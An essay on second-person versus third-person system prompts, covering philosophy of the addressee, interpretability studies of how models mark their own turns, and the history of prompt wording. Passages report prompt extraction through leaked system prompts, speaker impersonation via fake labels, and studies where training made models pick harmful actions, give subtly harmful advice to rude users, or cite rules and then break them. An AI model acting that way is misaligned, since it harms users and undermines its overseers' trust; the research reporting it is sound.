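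Developers can write part of the link into the prompt. Anthropic's "The assistant is Claude" gives the assistant role a proper name, so later sentences about Claude apply to the assistant's turns. "You are the assistant in the conversation below" identifies the addressee with a character, but it guides only an agent that takes itself to be the addressee. Adding a sentence to explain who the addressee is would raise the same problem. The rest of the link has to come from outside the description, for example from training or from the place where the text stops.

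A ghostwriter can manage without the first-person beliefs an agent needs. A short-tempered novelist can write patient replies for a patient nurse without ever thinking "I am patient". The same reasoning for an assistant is that the assistant is patient, the next line is the assistant's, and so the next line should be patient. This reasoning doesn't use "I", but "next" is still indexical and has the same role as "now" in the professor's belief about the meeting. In a transcript, the final label "AI:" shows whose line is next.

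A third-person preface can therefore work on a model that has no conception of itself, provided that the model connects "the assistant" with "AI:" and keeps track of whose line comes next. A second-person prompt can work in the same way if the model connects "you" with "AI:". The third-person wording gives more help with this connection because "AI assistant" and "AI:" share a word, whereas "you" could refer to any participant in the conversation or to someone outside it.

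### Candidates for "you"

The ghostwriter's version leaves open what "you" refers to when a developer addresses a model. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* (2025), Chalmers took up the closely related question of what users are talking to. To avoid assuming that language models have minds, Chalmers speaks of quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. A system has a quasi-belief if its behavior can be interpreted as though it had the belief, according to a passage quoted in Congdon's *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (2025). Chalmers admits that quasi-beliefs are easy to have, since even a robot vacuum cleaner with a map has them. They are enough for a modest kind of addressee, one that behaves as if it understood and complied with a sentence.

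*Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) describes Chalmers's five conditions for something to count as the party to a conversation. It must really process the inputs and produce the outputs, last through the conversation, and have coherent apparent beliefs and desires. The beliefs and desires that a theory attributes to it must be the ones it appears to have, and it must form a single unified system. Chalmers uses these conditions to compare several candidates.

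The trained network is the most obvious addressee of a second-person prompt, but Chalmers rejects it. A network, considered as a mathematical function, need not be running anywhere and doesn't change during a conversation. Its behavior also varies widely between contexts. One developer may be telling it "You are patient" while another is telling it "You are blunt", and a single addressee would have to be both.

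"You" might refer to a copy of the model running on particular hardware, since that copy at least does something. But the referent could then change between two turns of a conversation, because a service may process one in New York and the next in Texas. The same machine could also be "you" in many unrelated prompts, because a single processor may handle many conversations at once.

Identifying "you" with one conversation avoids both problems. One way to do this is to identify "you" with a virtual instance, which is a model running on a single conversation, regardless of which machines run it. Chalmers objects that a service can switch models partway through a conversation without seeming to replace the party the user is talking to. He therefore prefers a thread, a series of instances that each receive the conversation history of the one before. This history serves roughly as memory. A thread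 can include several machines and several models.

The last candidate is the assistant character. Chalmers considers individuating by character but doesn't favor it. Keeling and Street (2026) think characters plausibly have minds, and in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* they give "You are a helpful assistant" as an example of how developers specify a character. Beckmann and Butlin argue for taking stable characters, or personas, seriously because each has a recognizable set of beliefs, values and traits. On their two versions of this view, "you" could refer either to the assistant as it appears in one conversation or to a single assistant that appears in all the conversations where the model adopts that persona.

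If "you" refers to the character, the prompt may be creating the character it addresses. A novelist who writes "You are Tom, a retired sailor" in a notebook isn't informing Tom of anything, because Tom doesn't exist yet. This is a serious problem for a base model, which has no standing assistant character. It is milder for a tuned model, which, as Keeling and Street point out, may have a default character before anyone writes a prompt. "You are patient" can then modify that character, so this reading of "you" suits tuned models better.

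*The Artificial Self* (2026) treats the instance, the model and the persona as equally coherent places to draw the boundary of an AI's identity. If that is right, a developer who wants "you" to mean one of them may have to say which.

### The denial that anyone is there

The philosopher Jonathan Birch denies that any of these candidates is a lasting participant in the conversation. In a 2025 paper quoted by Keeling and Street, he argues that every step in a conversation is a separate processing event. One step may run in a data center in Vancouver, the next in Virginia and the next in Texas, with only the text of the conversation connecting them. Birch compares this to seeing a different doctor at every appointment, who may have complete notes from the last doctor but is still a different person.

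Birch allows that a single pass through a model could in principle have momentary mental states. "You" might then refer to a long series of addressees, none of which lasts long enough to be patient in the usual sense.

Keeling and Street answer that two running copies of the same model are unlike two doctors because the copies have identical dispositions. A second doctor who duplicated the first one's memories and dispositions would presumably continue the first one's mental life. This reply doesn't cover services that switch between different models, so they also argue that Birch looks for the character in the wrong place. In their view, a character arises between the user and the model as each anticipates the other, and it exists in the conversation, not inside any network. They compare it to a glider in Conway's Game of Life, a shape that travels across a grid although each cell only switches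 on or off. The comparison depends on a contested theory that something has beliefs if attributing them is the most efficient way to predict it. They use this theory without claiming to prove it.

Beckmann and Butlin object that Birch underestimates the connections between steps. As a model processes text, it stores intermediate results for every token and uses them to predict later ones. In Llama 3 70B, the prediction at token 101 uses 8 × 80 × 100 = 64,000 such connections, each carrying 128 numbers. Some of this information resembles a plan. When researchers asked Claude for a line to rhyme with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", a representation of "rabbit" was active before the model began writing the line, which ended with that word.

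These links show that a conversation has more internal continuity than a set of medical notes. They are weaker evidence of continuity when the conversation moves to another server, because the stored results are usually rebuilt from the transcript. The same model rebuilds them almost exactly. Beckmann and Butlin accept that this could count either as one interrupted instance or as a new instance that reconstructs its predecessor's history.

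The dispute matters much less for a system prompt than for a user who believes they have made a friend. The prompt stays in the text that the model processes, so no addressee has to remember it from an earlier turn. A series of momentary addressees that each receive "You are patient" could produce the same patient conversation as a single lasting one. Birch's argument undermines the idea of a persisting "you", but it isn't a reason for a developer to expect the prompt to fail.

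### Four hard cases

The candidates give different results when a prompt describes several characters, when a service changes models, or when a prompt assigns an identity the model doesn't have. In the table, "one conversation" means Chalmers's thread.

| Candidate for "you" | One model plays two characters | Another model takes over | "You are Napoleon" | "You are ChatGPT", sent to another company's model |
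|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained network | Writes both | Changes | False | False |
| Running copy | Writes both | Changes | False | False |
| One conversation | Includes both | Stays the same | False | False |
| Assistant character | Two separate referents | Can stay the same | True within the role | True of the role, misleading about the product |

Suppose a prompt reads "You will write a dialogue between two tutors. Ada is patient and Ben is blunt." Here "you" must refer to the writer of the whole dialogue, which could be the network, the running copy or the conversation. If the next sentence is "Ada, you are also a little deaf", "you" refers to a character, so no single candidate fits both sentences. Beckmann and Butlin mention the AI researcher Murray Shanahan's suggestion that the referent of a language model's "I" may vary with context, and the same seems to be true of "you". The third-person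 version avoids this problem by naming each character.

According to Chalmers, a conversation can remain one thread when a new model takes over. Beckmann and Butlin think it then contains successive minds. The new model can't use the old one's stored results, so it computes its own by processing the transcript from the beginning. In their example, the old model plans to end a line on "rabbit". If the switch comes after "His hunger", that plan could be lost, and the new model might finish the line with "grew into a lifelong habit". Keeling and Street could say that the character survives, as a part in a long-running play survives a change of actor.

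The system prompt still works after the change, because the new model processes "You are patient" along with the rest of the transcript. Congdon describes a more extreme case in which two models, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3 Sonnet, take turns generating single tokens. Congdon hadn't tried it but expected the result to be coherent, and concluded that threads, if they exist, exist at the scale of individual tokens. Any "you" that lasted for a whole answer would then have to be something other than a thread, perhaps a character.

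**"You are Napoleon".** By Kaplan's rule, "you" refers to the addressee even if the rest of the sentence describes someone else. The sentence is false if it is addressed to a network or a conversation, and a model that took it literally would make the same mistake as the man who believes he is Napoleon. But people rarely mean it literally. Keeling and Street describe two friends, Roberta and Callum, who play Dungeons & Dragons as the Ruthless Queen and Cadenza the Bard. If Callum tells Roberta "You are the Ruthless Queen", both know she is not a queen. "You" refers to the player, and "are" means roughly "are playing".

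Read this way, "You are Napoleon" is an instruction to a writer or performer about a character. It has almost the same effect as "The following is a conversation with Napoleon", which makes no claim about the model. If the user asks "Where were you born?", Corsica is the right answer for the character, but a user who has stopped playing and wants to know about the software needs a different one. Congdon raises a similar problem about telling a chatbot mid-conversation to act as a Python interpreter. The conversation continues, but the user is no longer talking to the same character.

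**"You are ChatGPT"** has the same form but is more likely to mislead, because a user might easily believe that another company's model is ChatGPT, whereas nobody mistakes a chatbot for Napoleon. A prompt can make "You are patient" true by causing patient answers, but it can't change which company trained the network, even if the character always claims to come from OpenAI. The third-person version, "The assistant is ChatGPT", would create the same false impression. A developer who only wants ChatGPT's manner could ask for that manner and leave out the name.

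### "You" as a conventional cue

A programmer might reply that this takes the wording too literally. Developers may write "You are" because tuned models have trained on many examples that begin that way. They may assume nothing about an addressee when they use the phrase, just as people write "Dear Sir" to men they don't hold dear.

This reply is right about the mechanism, because the model's next-token probabilities don't depend on whether "you" refers to anything. A developer can use the second person while agreeing with Birch, or without having any opinion about minds.

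The idea that "you" is a fixed cue is less convincing as an account of what the word does inside a prompt. A fixed cue has the same effect wherever it appears, but the effect of "you" depends on the words around it. Suppose a prompt says "You are speaking to a nurse. If she says you are wrong, check the dose before you answer." To respond suitably, the model has to connect each "you" with the assistant and "she" with the user. If the user then writes "My boss told me, 'You are too patient'", the quoted "you" refers to the user, and the assistant shouldn't become less patient.

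*Un-considering Contextual Information* (Oğuz, Bakman and Yaldiz, 2025) tested this kind of interpretation with 1,600 English multiple-choice questions. The models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did very well with "I" but struggled with "you", "here" and "tomorrow". Cues such as quotation marks improved results for some indexicals and worsened them for others. Much stronger models have since replaced the ones tested, and a question about the meaning of a passage differs from an instruction in a system message. Even so, the results suggest that a model has to work out what "you" refers to, which would be odd if the word were only a signal to start being helpful.

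The conventional view and the linking premise are compatible if the convention supplies the link. Developers could train a model on prompts that begin "Zork are patient", and "zork" would come to work like "you" if the examples consistently connected it with the assistant's turns. The model would have to distinguish the assistant's turns from everyone else's and apply the description to them, and researchers can test whether it does. It would not have to be a person or have a lasting self.

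## How a model connects a description with its own turns

A description of the assistant affects the assistant's turns only if the model connects the two. Researchers have looked for that connection in the activations of chat models (the numbers a model computes as it processes text) and in the behavior of models trained on documents about an assistant.

### Telling the assistant's turns from other text

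Li and colleagues tested whether 25 chat models treat text in the assistant's turns differently from the same text elsewhere. They wrote 150 short, neutral passages and placed each one, unchanged, in an assistant message, a user message and a system message, using each model's own chat template to mark the role. Since the models hadn't written the passages, a model's "own" message here means one that the template attributes to the assistant. Similarly, a deployed model's only record of what it wrote is the text of the conversation.

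A model processes text in a series of layers, and each layer represents every token as a long list of numbers. Researchers can measure the distance between two such lists, as they could between two points on a map. If D_AU is the distance between the assistant and user versions of a passage, and D_AS and D_US are the other two distances, the main measure is

R = D_US ÷ [(D_AU + D_AS) / 2]

If all three versions were equally far apart, R would be 1. A low value means the user and system versions are much closer to each other than to the assistant version. In Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, R was 0.26 after the first layer, so the assistant version was about four times as far from the other two as they were from each other.

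Li and colleagues calculated the same ratio for the user and system roles. A layer counted as marking the assistant's role if the assistant's ratio was the lowest of the three in at least 80% of the 75 passages reserved for testing. To qualify, a model needed at least one such layer beyond the first third of the network. Thirteen models qualified, and the researchers call the mark a "self-index".

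Each model was then asked who had written the message, with "You (the AI assistant)", the user and the system as the possible answers. Qwen3.8-27B chose "you" with a probability of 0.77 for assistant messages and at most 0.07 for the other two kinds. A model passed if its rate of "you" was at least 0.10 higher for assistant messages than for either other kind.

| Marks the assistant's role | Recognizes its own messages | Number of models | Examples |
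|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 7 | Qwen3.8-27B, gpt-oss-120b |
| Yes | No | 6 | phi-4, Granite-4.1-30B |
| No | Yes | 0 | None |
| No | No | 12 | Qwen3.6-27B, Qwen3.5-27B |

If marking and recognition were unrelated, the probability that all seven successful models would be among the thirteen is only 0.004. Capability doesn't seem to explain the pattern, since neither property tracked the models' scores on a test of graduate-level science. Qwen3.6-27B has the same architecture as Qwen3.8-27B but no mark. Li and colleagues suspect that the mark forms when developers train a model to act as an agent, which has to keep its own records separate from everything else in its context. They haven't tested this.

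The mark also affected the models' next-token predictions when nobody asked about authorship. Moving a passage from a user message to an assistant message changed the predictions within the passage. In the models that recognized their own messages, this change was typically about five times as large as the change from moving the passage to a system message instead. In models with neither property, it was about half as large.

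The results depend partly on the setup and formatting. In the main test, the passage opened the conversation, which is an unusual place for an assistant message, and Gemma-4-31B had no mark there. When the passage came after a user's request, the model had a mark and recognized its own messages. Qwen3.8-27B's template adds an empty reasoning block to each earlier assistant message. When the researchers removed that block and turned reasoning off, the probability of "you" fell from 0.79 to 0.10. With the block removed and reasoning on, it was 0.63. A model may therefore identify its turns largely by a detail of the template that the developer never sees.

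### Editing the mark

To test whether the models use the mark, Li and colleagues changed it while six of the models were running. At each layer, they found the eight directions along which the assistant and user versions of a passage differed most. They then replaced the assistant version's values along those directions with the user version's and changed nothing else. The rate of "you" fell from 99% to about 3% for gpt-oss-120b, and to 7% or less in all six models.

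The opposite edit made models claim the user's messages as their own, though less reliably. It closed about half the gap between user and assistant messages for gpt-oss-120b, but only 9% for GLM-5.3-Flash. Edits along eight random directions had much less effect in most models, and the models could still report the last number in a passage or multiply two numbers. The evidence is weaker for EXAONE-4.0.1-32B, which claimed only 24% of its own messages before any edit.

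A guessing game came closer to the problem of the linking premise. One player thinks of a number and the other guesses it. The model is given a message whose writer says they have the secret number. It is never asked who wrote the message, but it must work this out to know which part to play. If the model wrote the message, it should tell the user to guess. Otherwise, it should guess.

Without edits, Qwen3.8-27B, GLM-5.3-Flash and both gpt-oss models chose the right part in the trial games. Removing the mark made gpt-oss-120b switch parts in every game under one version of the rules. With reasoning off, Qwen3.8-27B played the same part after this edit, even though it stopped identifying its messages as its own when asked directly. It may have had another way to work out its part. EXAONE-4.0.1-32B nearly always played the person with the secret, regardless of who had written the announcement,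 so it had the description but applied it to the wrong party.

The announcement in this game is in the assistant's own turn, whereas a preface or system prompt is outside it. A model can use the mark to identify the assistant's turns, but it still has to apply "You are patient" from the system message to those turns. The twelve models without a mark are also chat models that take system prompts, so the mark may not be necessary for applying the description. A model could follow the role headers without treating the assistant's role as more distinctive than the other two.

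### Attaching a trait to a speaker

In *Slot Machines*, Bogdan and Lindsey (2026) studied how a model keeps track of which trait belongs to which character. They gave Qwen3-32B lists of eight characters, each with a four-sentence description that implied a trait, such as patience or bravery. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts the trait from the model's activations. With this probe, they found two largely separate codes, which they call slots, one for the trait of the character under discussion and one for the trait of the previous character.

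In another version, the user and the assistant took turns describing characters, and each described themselves once. The assistant's self-description began "Me: I wake at dawn without alarms". The model stored these traits in the same slots and in the same way as those of invented third parties, and the probe detected no slot reserved for the assistant. Bogdan and Lindsey saw no special treatment of self-descriptions in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct or Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct either. The game may have affected these results, because the opening message invited both sides to describe "a hypothetical third party character or ourselves", and a model could reasonably treat "Me" as one more character.

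This result may not contradict the evidence for a self-index, because the two studies measured different things. Li and colleagues asked who wrote a message, and Bogdan and Lindsey asked whom a trait belongs to. A model could mark the assistant's turns and still store the assistant's traits the same way it stores anyone else's. The studies also used different models, so Qwen3-32B might not mark the assistant's turns.

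Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, found something similar in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Its representations of emotions reflected whichever emotion was relevant at the current point in the text, and were not a continuous record of the state of the assistant or anyone else. The model could still keep track of a character's emotions by looking back at earlier tokens. It might look back at a system prompt in the same way, since the prompt stays in the text.

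A model doesn't necessarily use all the information in its activations. In the text "Alice is tall. Bob is cool", Qwen3-32B also encoded Alice's height on the words about Bob. When Bogdan and Lindsey replaced that second copy with a different trait, the model's answer about who was tall didn't change, because it answered from the words about Alice. The six models that mark their own messages without recognizing them are a similar case.

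Combining two facts in one sentence can also make them harder for a model to recall. Given "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food" and a second sentence with the roles reversed, Qwen3-32B did barely better than chance at recalling who did what. Most models were almost perfect when each fact had its own sentence, and Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro were usually correct even when the facts were combined. A developer using an older model might therefore avoid a preface like "The assistant drafts and the user edits the letters."

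Neither study compared "You are patient" with "The assistant is patient". The passages Li and colleagues used contained no first or second person, and Bogdan and Lindsey changed the third person only to the first. The results are relevant to how a model links a description to a speaker, but they can't show which wording makes the link easier. A direct test could use a probe to measure how strongly the model represents patience at the start of the assistant's reply after each sentence.

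In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) compared Gemma-3-4B-IT in its default role, in roles assigned with the second-person "You are" (including an English teacher and a dog called Poppy), and as the writer of a story about other characters. They broke the model's activations into features, which are recurring patterns that often correspond to recognizable concepts. At the middle of the three layers they examined, the default assistant shared 44 features with the assigned roles but only 7 with the story.

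When the researchers strengthened some of the shared features, the role became more like the ordinary assistant. For example, a character might start repeatedly offering help or admit to being an AI. "You are Poppy" therefore seems to produce an assistant playing a dog. The researchers confirmed their main findings on Llama-3.1-8B, but both models are small. The story condition also changed the task, not just the grammar, because narrating a character differs from speaking as one. A preface introducing "a conversation with Poppy" might activate many of the same features as "You are Poppy" if the model still answered in the assistant's turns.

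### Descriptions learned in training

A developer can also put a description in the training data instead of the prompt. The model then has to recall the description and recognize that it applies to the current speaker. Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) call this out-of-context reasoning in *Taken out of context*. Lewis's amnesiac could not manage the second step, recognizing that a description applied to him, from the library's books alone.

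Berglund and colleagues trained base models on third-person descriptions of seven invented chatbots, including Pangolin, which answers in German. The training data contained no examples of their responses. The test prompt then named a chatbot and gave it an input, without mentioning the chatbot's task.

| Training data for the largest GPT-3 model | Correct behavior |
|---|---|
| None | 2% |
| One description of each chatbot, repeated 300 times | At most 6% |
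| 300 paraphrases of each description | 17% |
| Paraphrases, plus examples of three other chatbots at work | 37% |

Training on paraphrases of a description helped the model use the fact, while repeating one sentence taught it to reproduce that sentence. Scores varied widely between tasks. In the last condition, the model always produced the fixed sentence assigned to a chatbot called Quokka but never answered in German as another chatbot, Pangolin. Even the smallest models could learn to recall the descriptions, so acting on them was the harder part. The best score dropped to 9% when the prompt replaced the chatbot's name with a phrase like "Latent's AI assistant", which required the model to combine two facts from its training.

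Berglund and colleagues tried several prompts, including one that began "You are Pangolin" and one that began "Pangolin is given the input". The largest GPT-3 model scored 42% with the second-person version and 37% with the third-person one. The next largest did better with the third-person version, scoring 29% against 20%. The comparison was also confounded, because the second-person format had appeared in training, in the examples of other chatbots, and it encouraged the model to reason before answering.

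GPT-3 is several generations old, and researchers have since tested other links between a description and a speaker. A model can also come to describe itself in a way that matches its behavior. According to *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained models to make risky choices, and in some cases the models then described themselves as risky. Nobody had given them that description, so they had connected a pattern in their own answers with the word "I".

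In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) linked descriptions to the model through the general category of AI systems. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on ordinary text, and for some models added documents about AI systems that behave well or badly in high-stakes situations. They then told the models "You are an AI assistant" and had them choose between two actions. The base model with no added documents chose the harmful action 45% of the time. Documents about well-behaved AIs reduced this to 9%, and documents about badly behaved ones raised it to 51%.

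After identical instruction tuning, and with a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behavior, the figures were 34% for the ordinary model and 9% for the one trained on good examples. Third-person documents can therefore affect a character that a later prompt addresses as "you". But a model that had only learned to prefer the better option would get similar scores. Giving the same choices to a human character would show how much the effect depends on the character being an AI.

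Whether a description is about an AI or a human may matter less than it seems. *Story Imprinting* (2026) reports that an assistant can pick up traits from third-person stories that contain only humans. In one experiment, GPT-4.1 was trained on 6,000 stories, 100 of which featured a helpful person who began giving subtly harmful advice after being insulted. The model then gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations with a rude user and in none with a polite one. In preliminary tests, stories about AIs did not have a significantly greater effect than stories about people.

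Resemblance between a character and the assistant made more difference. When helpful characters in stories responded to a certain phrase by talking about bees and dismissive ones by talking about crows, the assistant copied the helpful characters about 50% of the time and the dismissive ones about 10%. The researchers also swapped the animals to rule out a preference for bees. A system prompt asking for a dismissive assistant reversed the pattern, so the model had learned both habits and used the one that suited the current speaker.

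The stories in this experiment were assistant messages, written in reply to a user who asked for a story, so the training could have affected the assistant partly because the text was in its turns. The researchers found a similar pattern in a base model trained on the stories as plain documents, which makes this explanation less likely. The effect was much weaker when they mixed the stories with ordinary training text.

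Resemblance can connect a model's turns with a description even when the description is not in the prompt. *Behavioral Couplings* (2026) describes models trained first on documents about a character and then on examples of one of the character's habits. The second stage also brought out another of the character's habits, although no prompt identified the character.

A few contrary examples can weaken such links. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) trained a model on 190 million tokens about dispatchers who choose trading ships according to a charter instead of maximizing profit. The model was then trained on 8,192 examples of choosing a ship, in which the charter and profit always favored the same one. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. Replacing 164 of the examples with ones that favored profit cut this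 to 13%.

The model's knowledge of the charter hardly changed, and in conversation it endorsed the rules about as often as before. Descriptions also worked less well when the documents didn't show anyone following them. In a related experiment, a model that reasons before answering sometimes quoted the charter word for word in its reasoning, then chose the most profitable ship anyway.

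## Why second-person address became the convention

In 2021, developers usually introduced a chatbot by describing it. By mid-2023, "You are a helpful assistant" had become a stock phrase. Research papers and documentation from those years show fairly clearly what changed in the models and when, although leaks are the only source for part of the history of ChatGPT's prompt. None of the developers' documents discussed here explains the new wording, so the reasons for it are less clear.

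### Training a preface into a model

Anthropic's 2021 prompt worked only while it stayed at the top of the conversation. The models that Askell and colleagues used could process 8,192 tokens at a time, and the prompt left room for about 1,500. It also took computing time and memory. The researchers used context distillation to keep the prompt's effect without its text.

1. They put the full prompt and the label "Human:" in front of many samples of text. Half the samples were ordinary pre-training data. The rest were questions from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites, with the label "Assistant:" before each answer.
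2. They ran their largest model on this text. At every position, they stored the 50 most probable next tokens and their probabilities.
3. They removed the prompt and trained models of every size to give the same probabilities without it.

The training minimized this quantity:

L(θ) = D_KL(p₀(X | C) ‖ p_θ(X))

C is the prompt, X is the text after it, p₀ is the original model and p_θ is the model in training, with parameters θ. D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. For a single next token x, it is

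Σₓ p₀(x | C) × log [p₀(x | C) ÷ p_θ(x)]

In an invented example, the original model begins a reply with "Sure" with probability 0.6 when it has the prompt and 0.1 when it doesn't. If all other tokens count as one category, the divergence is 0.75. Training that raises the probability without the prompt from 0.1 to 0.4 reduces the divergence to 0.08, and raising it to 0.6 reduces the divergence to zero. Askell and colleagues made a similar simplification with 51 categories, one for each of the 50 stored tokens and one for everything else.

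On many of the tests, the distilled models did about as well as the prompted ones. Paid workers preferred the prompted model's response about 53% of the time, which is weak evidence that distillation slightly reduced quality. Ordinary training on the prompt's text worked less well than distillation, but the difference became much smaller when the researchers put two sample conversations before the test questions.

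After distillation, the model behaved like the assistant in the preface even without the preface. Askell and colleagues suggested repeating the process, which they compared to giving a model a long-term memory or "pseudo-identity". A developer who wanted shorter answers from such a model could ask for them in one sentence, in either person, without introducing the whole conversation again. The method gave developers no reason to prefer "you", since the training text still had a third-person preface and written labels.

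### Training on requests

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained GPT-3 on requests to produce a group of models called InstructGPT. Contractors wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts for GPT-3 to imitate. They then ranked several answers to each of a larger set of prompts, and a second model learned to predict the rankings. OpenAI used that model's predictions as the reward in further training. Contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time. They also preferred those of a version with 1.3 billion parameters, although GPT-3 had 175 billion.

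At first, OpenAI had few requests to train on. People didn't often send instructions to GPT-3, presumably because it was better at continuing documents, so contractors had to write prompts. They supplied 11,295 of the 12,725 prompts in the first stage of training. Once an early InstructGPT model was available to customers in 2021, OpenAI could collect requests from its users.

Ouyang and colleagues invented two lists of sample prompts, modeled on real usage, that show how differently people prompted GPT-3 and InstructGPT. A GPT-3 user who wanted a sentence corrected would write "Original:", the faulty sentence, and then "Standard American English:" with nothing after it. An InstructGPT user would write "Rewrite the following text to be more light-hearted". Prompts for tasks had largely become commands, though contractors still labeled about 18% of the prompts in the first stage of training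 as text to continue.

Chatbot prompts hardly changed. Both lists include the third-person preface about a helpful, creative, clever and very friendly assistant. The other chat prompts for InstructGPT introduce a sarcastic chatbot called Marv and "a conversation with an enlightened Buddha". In Marv's transcript, "You:" labels the human's lines, so "you" refers to the person and the chatbot has a name. Only one prompt in the InstructGPT list gives the model a role with "You are". It begins "You are a very serious professor" and sets a task, checking for missing citations, rather than a conversation.

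### From "Assistant is" to "You are ChatGPT"

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, with a hidden prompt that users soon tried to make it repeat. *A List of Leaked System Prompts* (Rickard, 2023) collects several leaked prompts from ChatGPT and other products. The table combines the leaked openings of OpenAI's prompts with one that the company published.

| Date | Opening | Where it comes from | Status |
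|---|---|---|---|
| December 1, 2022 | "Assistant is a large language model trained by OpenAI" | ChatGPT | Leak |
| March 2023 | "You are ChatGPT, a large language model trained by OpenAI" | OpenAI's documentation | Published example |
| April 2024 | The same as in March 2023, with a mention of GPT-4's architecture | An OpenAI model that a public testing site offered under another name | Leak |
| August 2025 | "You are an AI assistant accessed via an API" | GPT-5, as supplied to developers | Leak, unconfirmed |

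A leaked prompt is weaker evidence than a published one, because a chatbot can make up instructions or repeat them inaccurately. But the December 2022 wording has good support, because Microsoft's *Work with chat completions models* recommends the same sentence for imitating ChatGPT. Microsoft sold access to OpenAI's models and had good reason to know what worked with them, although the page doesn't state that ChatGPT ever used the sentence.

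The 2023 wording comes from a file about Chat Markup Language (ChatML), the format in which ChatGPT's models received messages. Rickard (2023), in *ChatML and the ChatGPT API*, quoted it on March 2, 2023, just after OpenAI made the model available to developers. In OpenAI's example, the system message opens with "You are ChatGPT", followed by a command to answer as concisely as possible and then two dates. This sample doesn't prove that the public chatbot used the same words, but the 2024 leak makes it likely that OpenAI adopted them at some point. Willison (2024), the programmer and blogger who reported that leak, cautioned that a system prompt influences a model but may not be truthful. In this case, an error message later confirmed that the model was OpenAI's, as the prompt had indicated. Willison (2025) thought the GPT-5 text was probably accurate but couldn't confirm it.

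Zheng, Pei and colleagues (2023), in *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful*, say that ChatGPT's default prompt included "You are a helpful assistant", and use this as their example of a commercial system prompt. The wording matches neither the December leak nor OpenAI's sample. They may have meant the default that developers commonly used with the same model.

OpenAI's main argument for ChatML was security. If a developer pastes a user's words into a plain transcript, the user can type a fake label to impersonate another speaker. Reserved tokens let the model distinguish the developer's text from the user's if the software stops users from entering those tokens. OpenAI also admitted in the file that it had trained the first ChatGPT models on only a few system messages, so examples in user messages influenced them much more. It advised developers to try putting instructions in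 a user message if they didn't work in a system message.

Other companies had no common style at this stage. In the leaks that Rickard collected, the prompt for GitHub's programming assistant starts with "You are an AI programming assistant" but switches to "Copilot MUST" for several rules. Microsoft's Bing prompt describes a character called Sydney in the third person. Snapchat's prompt tells the model to pretend it is talking with a friend, includes the line "Your name is MyAI" and then describes MyAI in the third person. The prompt from the search company Perplexity, dated December 2022, consists of commands about how to answer and gives the model no identity.

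### System messages in the training data

A model has to follow its system message throughout a conversation, and early tuned models were bad at this. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's paper on its chat models, reports that the first versions tended to stop following an instruction such as "Act as Oscar Wilde" after a few turns. Meta addressed this with Ghost Attention, a variant of context distillation.

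The researchers added one instruction to every user message in a dialogue with several turns, then had their latest model write a reply. The reply was likely to follow the instruction because the model had just received it. They then deleted the instruction from all the user messages except the first and trained the model to produce the same reply. The assistant's earlier messages came from the original dialogue and might not follow the instruction, so the researchers excluded the tokens of earlier turns from the training loss to avoid teaching the model to imitate those messages.

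Anthropic's distillation had removed the whole prompt, whereas Meta's removed only the reminders. Meta's trained model followed the instruction for more than 20 turns, until the conversation filled the context window. It also kept following an instruction to answer in haiku, although that instruction was not in the training data.

*Llama 2* gives examples of simple instructions, such as "You enjoy" followed by a hobby, "Speak in" followed by a language and "Act as" followed by a public figure, which the researchers combined in various ways. All of them address the model, explicitly or implicitly. But half the time the researchers shortened the final message, so that an order to always act as Napoleon became "Figure: Napoleon", which has no grammatical person but served the same purpose as the full command. Meta was evidently trying to make the model follow a system message in any form.

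The code that Meta released with Llama 2 in July 2023 had a default prompt beginning "You are a helpful, respectful and honest assistant." Microsoft trained Orca, a research model from the month before, on answers from OpenAI's ChatGPT and GPT-4, and obtained many of those answers with system messages that began "You are an AI assistant".

### Five possible explanations

Developers could have had several reasons to prefer "You are", and each would have left different traces in the record.

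| Explanation | What one would expect to find |
|---|---|
| Developers tuned models on commands, which address someone | "You" arrives with instruction tuning, first in prompts for tasks |
| Chat templates identify the speakers | Third-person wording lasts as long as written speaker labels |
| Training put the character into the model's weights | Prompts get shorter, and the assistant appears even without one |
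| People find it natural to give orders to a "you" | Some write "You are" before OpenAI publishes examples of it |
| Developers copied OpenAI's examples and trained on its models' outputs | The same phrases spread after March 2023, including to other companies' models |

**Tuning on commands** fits the timing of the change in task prompts. The sample prompts from Ouyang and colleagues moved from unfinished documents to commands, and their "very serious professor" prompt shows that a command could include a role. Tuning on thousands of requests also gives a model a reason to treat "you" as the assistant, which a base model has little reason to do. But chat prompts for InstructGPT stayed in the third person despite this training. Commands also don't need "You are". Perplexity's leaked prompt had no such sentence, and in one example in OpenAI's ChatML file the whole instruction is "Translate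 from English to French".

Commands may still have encouraged "You are" indirectly. ChatGPT's leaked prompt from December 2022 describes the assistant and contains no orders, while OpenAI's example from March 2023 has both "You are ChatGPT" and an order to be concise. Writing "You are ChatGPT. Answer briefly" is easier than switching from "Assistant is" to a command in the next sentence. But commands don't require "You are". A sample prompt for a tax chatbot in Microsoft's guide begins "Assistant is an intelligent chatbot", then includes an instruction for what to do "if you're unsure of an answer".

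Chat templates replaced one function of the preface by connecting the description with the assistant's turns. OpenAI trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on special tokens that separate the parts of a prompt, according to Microsoft's *Chat Markup Language ChatML (Preview)*. A developer can then write "you" and rely on the format to show whose behavior the sentence is about.

The format didn't require the change to second person. Microsoft's guide uses both "Assistant is" and "You are" in the same kind of system message, sometimes a few paragraphs apart. A template can even make the third person easier to use, because "Assistant" is also the name of a role. ChatGPT's first reported prompt has no "the" before "Assistant", so the word reads almost like a proper name and matches the role in the header.

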